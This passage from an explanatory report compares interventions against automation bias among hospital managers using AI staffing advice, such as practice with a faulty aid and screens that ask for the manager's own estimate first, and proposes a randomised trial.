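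| Confidence as a count | No clear change | Reliance followed the AI's confidence | Seconds per decision | One session |
| Recording a reason for changes | No figure | Fewer needless changes to forecasts | Minutes per override | One experiment |
| Four-minute AI literacy text | 48.7%, compared with 55.9% (possibly chance) | Wrong rejections rose from 19.1% to 36.8% | 4 minutes | One session |
| Practice with an aid that misses faults | 18% overlooked the first miss, compared with 80% | No figure | Several hours | One week, in a related experiment |

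Practice produced the largest improvement, but only for the kind of fault that people had practised. A forcing step doesn't require knowing in advance how the software fails, but it can't give a manager a good estimate of her own. Without AI, people in the meal experiment found the right ingredient only about half the time, which limited how much thinking first could help them.

A screen change can also take more time than it seems to. If a ward manager spends one extra minute on each of 90 shifts a month, that adds up to 18 hours a year, compared with 8 hours for two four-hour practice afternoons. If she has to decide first on only the 15 most unusual shifts each month, the extra time falls to 3 hours a year.

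It is unclear whether the effects of a changed screen last longer than those of training. A new manager sees the changed screen on her first day, whereas training has to be repeated whenever someone leaves. But the meal, maze and skin-image sessions lasted about 20 minutes or less, so they don't show what happens over months of use. After six months, a manager who has to enter her own number might type last week's to get past the step. Raji and Liu cite research on sepsis warnings in which even a few bad predictions could make clinicians tire of the alerts, and people may tire of required steps like this one too.

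Teaching people to pause and question themselves without a prompt from the screen has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals who learned about thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, and another study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. A screen that asks for the manager's own number before showing the AI's at least doesn't rely on her remembering to pause. The screen still matters when training is thorough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

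Practice and changes to the screen might work best together, since practice can teach a manager where the software fails and the screen can prompt her to use that knowledge on the right shifts. A hospital group could test this by randomly assigning managers to practice, a screen where they enter their own decision before seeing the recommendation, both or neither. Three months later, all the managers would work through the same set of past shifts, some with errors deliberately added to the recommendations, and the hospital group would count the errors they caught and the sound recommendations they rejected.
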